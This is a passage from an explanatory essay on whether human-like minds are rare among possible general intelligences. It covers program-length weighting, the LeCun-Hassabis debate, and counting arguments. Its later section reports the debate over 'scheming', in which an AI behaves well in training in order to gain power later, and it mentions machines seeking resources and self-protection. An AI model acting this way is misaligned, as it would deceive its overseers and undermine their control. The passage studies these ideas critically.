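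Weighting programs by 2^(−length) instead favours short programs that can learn almost anything, however long they take. Suppose a general learner takes 10,000 bits and each human-like mind takes a million. Even if there are 2^900,000 different human-like minds, their combined weight is only 2^(−100,000), while the learner's is 2^(−10,000). If the learner worked like AIXItl and had to search programs of up to a million bits, it would need more than 2^1,000,000 steps for each action, so it could never act in our universe.

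Counting running time, as Levin's Kt does, can reverse this result. If we adapt Kt to agents by adding the logarithm of the number of steps behind each action, searching all programs of up to a million bits adds about a million bits to the learner's complexity. The learner then loses its advantage over minds whose programs are a million bits long, provided that those programs run reasonably fast. Human-like minds would still be only part of the total, along with every other fast mind of similar length, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

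These numbers are only illustrative, since no one knows the length of the shortest program for a human-like mind. It might be surprisingly short if a program could simulate a simple world until life evolved and then reproduce the behavior of one inhabitant. The result also depends on the reference machine. Hibbard's method of building a machine around one environment works for minds too. If the machine is built so that the one-bit program 1 runs a human-like mind, such minds get at least half of the weight.

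A third method weights minds by how often some real process produces them. If people are the only general intelligences that exist so far, all general intelligences are human-like by this count. But this sample comes from one planet, and evolution elsewhere may have worked differently. How artificial systems would change the count depends on how people build them. Developers train language models to predict human writing, which favours human-like behaviour, though the process that produces the behaviour may not be human-like. Training a program only by having it compete against copies of itself would not favour human-like behaviour in this way.

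One commenter on the 2026 post doubted that the choice of method matters much. Of all the possible parameter settings of a vast neural network, the commenter argued, some would produce a superintelligence, but only a minute fraction of those would be friendly to people, and changing this would require building a lot of specific information into the weighting. The post's author replied that, of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce one with legs, and most would produce little more than a lump of brain, yet evolution has produced legs again and again.

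The example is a guess about DNA, but it shows why a property can be rare among possible things and common among those that exist. The commenter is right that something has to supply the missing information. Evolution supplied it for legs, because legs helped animals survive. Human writing contains a lot of information about human behaviour, so training on it could supply what is missing for human-like minds.

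### What agents want

People who make the rarity claim often care most about goals, because they want to know whether an artificial mind would value what we value. Legg and Hutter's framework doesn't cover this because, as they explain, the goal is implicit in the environment, which provides the rewards. If an episode can end in ten ways, someone might rank those endings from best to worst in any of 3,628,800 orders, and the class of environments can include a separate environment that rewards each order. Υ depends on how well an agent satisfies whichever order it faces. Goals vary only between environments, and every agent has the same assigned task of collecting reward.

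This also affects which agents count as generally intelligent. A very capable agent with fixed goals of its own may ignore the rewards, as the cat ignored its treat, and score poorly. A high minimum score would therefore exclude many agents with unusual values from the count, and it might exclude some people. But an agent that collects reward only as a means to some other end scores the same as one that wants nothing else, as long as they act alike, so we can't tell from the ranking how varied the values of high-scoring agents are.

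Yampolskiy describes two views that bear on this more directly, though neither follows from Υ. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Steve Omohundro argued that intelligent machines would still tend to share certain aims that people also have, including acquiring resources and protecting themselves. If Omohundro is right, a loose definition of human-like goals might cover most general intelligences, but one that required caring about children or music might cover very few.

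### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

In December 2025 two prominent AI researchers argued in public about whether human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on the podcast The Information Bottleneck that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Sullivan (2025) reported the remark on 20 December in *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided*, and The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* gives both sides of the exchange that followed.

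LeCun thinks people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, even though human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. His main example was chess, at which he said "we suck" because searching through many possible moves takes more memory than the brain has. He also pointed out that computers mastered calculus decades ago, while robots still can't do what any cat can.

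Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in what it learns. But he argued that the brain's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, because brains are approximate Turing machines. He also found it amazing that creatures evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the 747.

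Goldfeder, Wyder and LeCun answered in February 2026 with Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. They wrote that Elon Musk had made the same objection as Hassabis. Goldfeder and colleagues deny that people have either kind of intelligence. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they consider far from obvious, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can represent only an "infinitesimal fraction" of possible functions. Magnus Carlsen, the world's best chess player, is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays far better.

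A small example illustrates the point about functions. A function that gives a yes-or-no answer to every 10-bit input has to cover 2¹⁰, or 1,024, inputs, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such functions. A system that can store only 100 bits about the function has at most 2¹⁰⁰ possible descriptions, so it can represent at most one function in 2⁹²⁴. LeCun has made the same kind of argument about human sight, using patterns of a million bits.

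However, this limit applies to every system that could exist. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible inputs of 300 bits, twice the number of bits that Lloyd estimated the universe can hold. Even a computer that used the whole universe as its memory could therefore represent only a vanishingly small fraction of the yes-or-no functions of 300 bits. If that made a mind specialised, no possible mind would be general, and calling people specialised would not distinguish them from anything else. Almost all of these functions also have no pattern, so an agent could only memorise their answers. The argument is based on the number of possible tasks, not possible minds, so it gives no estimate of how many other general intelligences resemble us.

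Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines has the opposite weakness. Yampolskiy mentions a universal Turing machine with only 22 instructions, which could run any program if someone supplied the program and enough tape. Nobody would call that table of rules highly intelligent. Hassabis claims more than this for the brain, which he says can learn anything computable and not merely carry it out. But being a Turing machine doesn't guarantee the ability to learn, and knowing what a brain could theoretically learn in unlimited time doesn't help much in comparing people with other agents that must act within a lifetime.

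Υ fits neither position very well, because it measures intelligence by degree, and an agent can have some universal intelligence without mastering every computable environment. Goldfeder and colleagues reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible, arguing that no finite system could be strong at so vast a set of tasks. They reason that finite energy divided among infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. But an agent need not divide its effort equally when the tasks have very unequal weights, and finite look-up tables can in principle come as close as one likes to AIXI's score.

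Their case for specialisation is more useful when they turn to evolution. They argue that organisms face trade-offs, so getting better in one niche often means getting worse in another, and natural selection favours designs that suit local conditions. If so, different niches should produce different minds, as Sloman's work also suggests. This supports the idea that possible minds are varied, but it also suggests that systems people select for human tasks might become more like us, at least in what they can do.

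### From counting minds to predicting them

The rarity claim has practical consequences when someone uses it to predict that the general intelligences we build will probably be unlike us, because most possible ones are. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) attacked an argument with the same structure about "scheming", in which an AI system behaves well during training in order to gain power later. The argument, which Joe Carlsmith had set out in a report, is that training should be expected to produce a schemer, because many different goals could lead a system to scheme, while a system that didn't scheme would need fairly specific goals to do well in training.

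Belrose and Pope apply this reasoning to a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair has more than 430 million digits. Almost all the assignments that are right for the 992 pairs in the network's training data are wrong for nearly all the others, so by this reasoning the network should fail on new pairs. But such networks do learn to add pairs they haven't seen correctly.

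Networks that fail in this way exist. Belrose and Pope cite Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained a network to do badly on new data. They found parameter settings with almost perfect results on the training data but less than 53% accuracy on new data, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training avoided these settings and reached a nearby one that was 98.5% accurate on new data.

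Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat all possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. Dice land on each face equally often only because their makers designed them to. If we applied the rule to the angles at which a die might come to rest, we would expect dice to often end up balanced on a corner.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted parameter settings instead of functions, because training adjusts a network's parameters and many settings can compute the same function. Suppose a network has 1,000 bits of memory. Storing the training examples in a table takes 600 bits and leaves 400 for arbitrary answers to everything else, so 2⁴⁰⁰ settings do this. A simple rule takes 50 bits, and the other 950 can hold anything without affecting the answers,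 so 2⁹⁵⁰ settings implement the rule. Since far more settings implement the simple rule, the network should generalise.

The same arithmetic gave short programs more weight among strings of a trillion bits. It lets counting handle the addition example, but only by replacing equal weight for every function with a preference for simple ones. Whether human-like minds are rare would then depend on how simply a network can represent them, compared with other minds that do equally well in training. Hubinger himself said that researchers don't understand the parameters of real networks well enough to count them effectively.

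Carlsmith defended a looser version of his argument with an analogy. Suppose we know only that Bob ate at a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. It seems reasonable to think he probably ate Chinese food. If we learn that Bob loves Mexican food and hates Chinese food, we should change our minds. Carlsmith accepted that evidence about what training favours can similarly quickly outweigh the count. He also pressed Belrose and Pope to explain how else we should reason when we know nothing about Bob.

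Counting restaurants helps estimate where Bob ate because each restaurant is a separate possibility. Minds don't divide into obvious units, so counting them is a much weaker starting point. *Counting arguments in AI safety* takes the middle position that a count gives some evidence but should be given less weight the further it is from how developers train systems.

Langosco and colleagues trained a program to collect a coin in a video game, but the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to go right rather than to find the coin. Placing the coin at random in a couple of per cent of the training episodes was enough to correct this. The number of conceivable goals was the same in both cases, and a small change in training determined which one the program pursued. Training on human behaviour may likewise produce systems that act like people in familiar situations,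 but only tests in unfamiliar ones can show how far the likeness extends.
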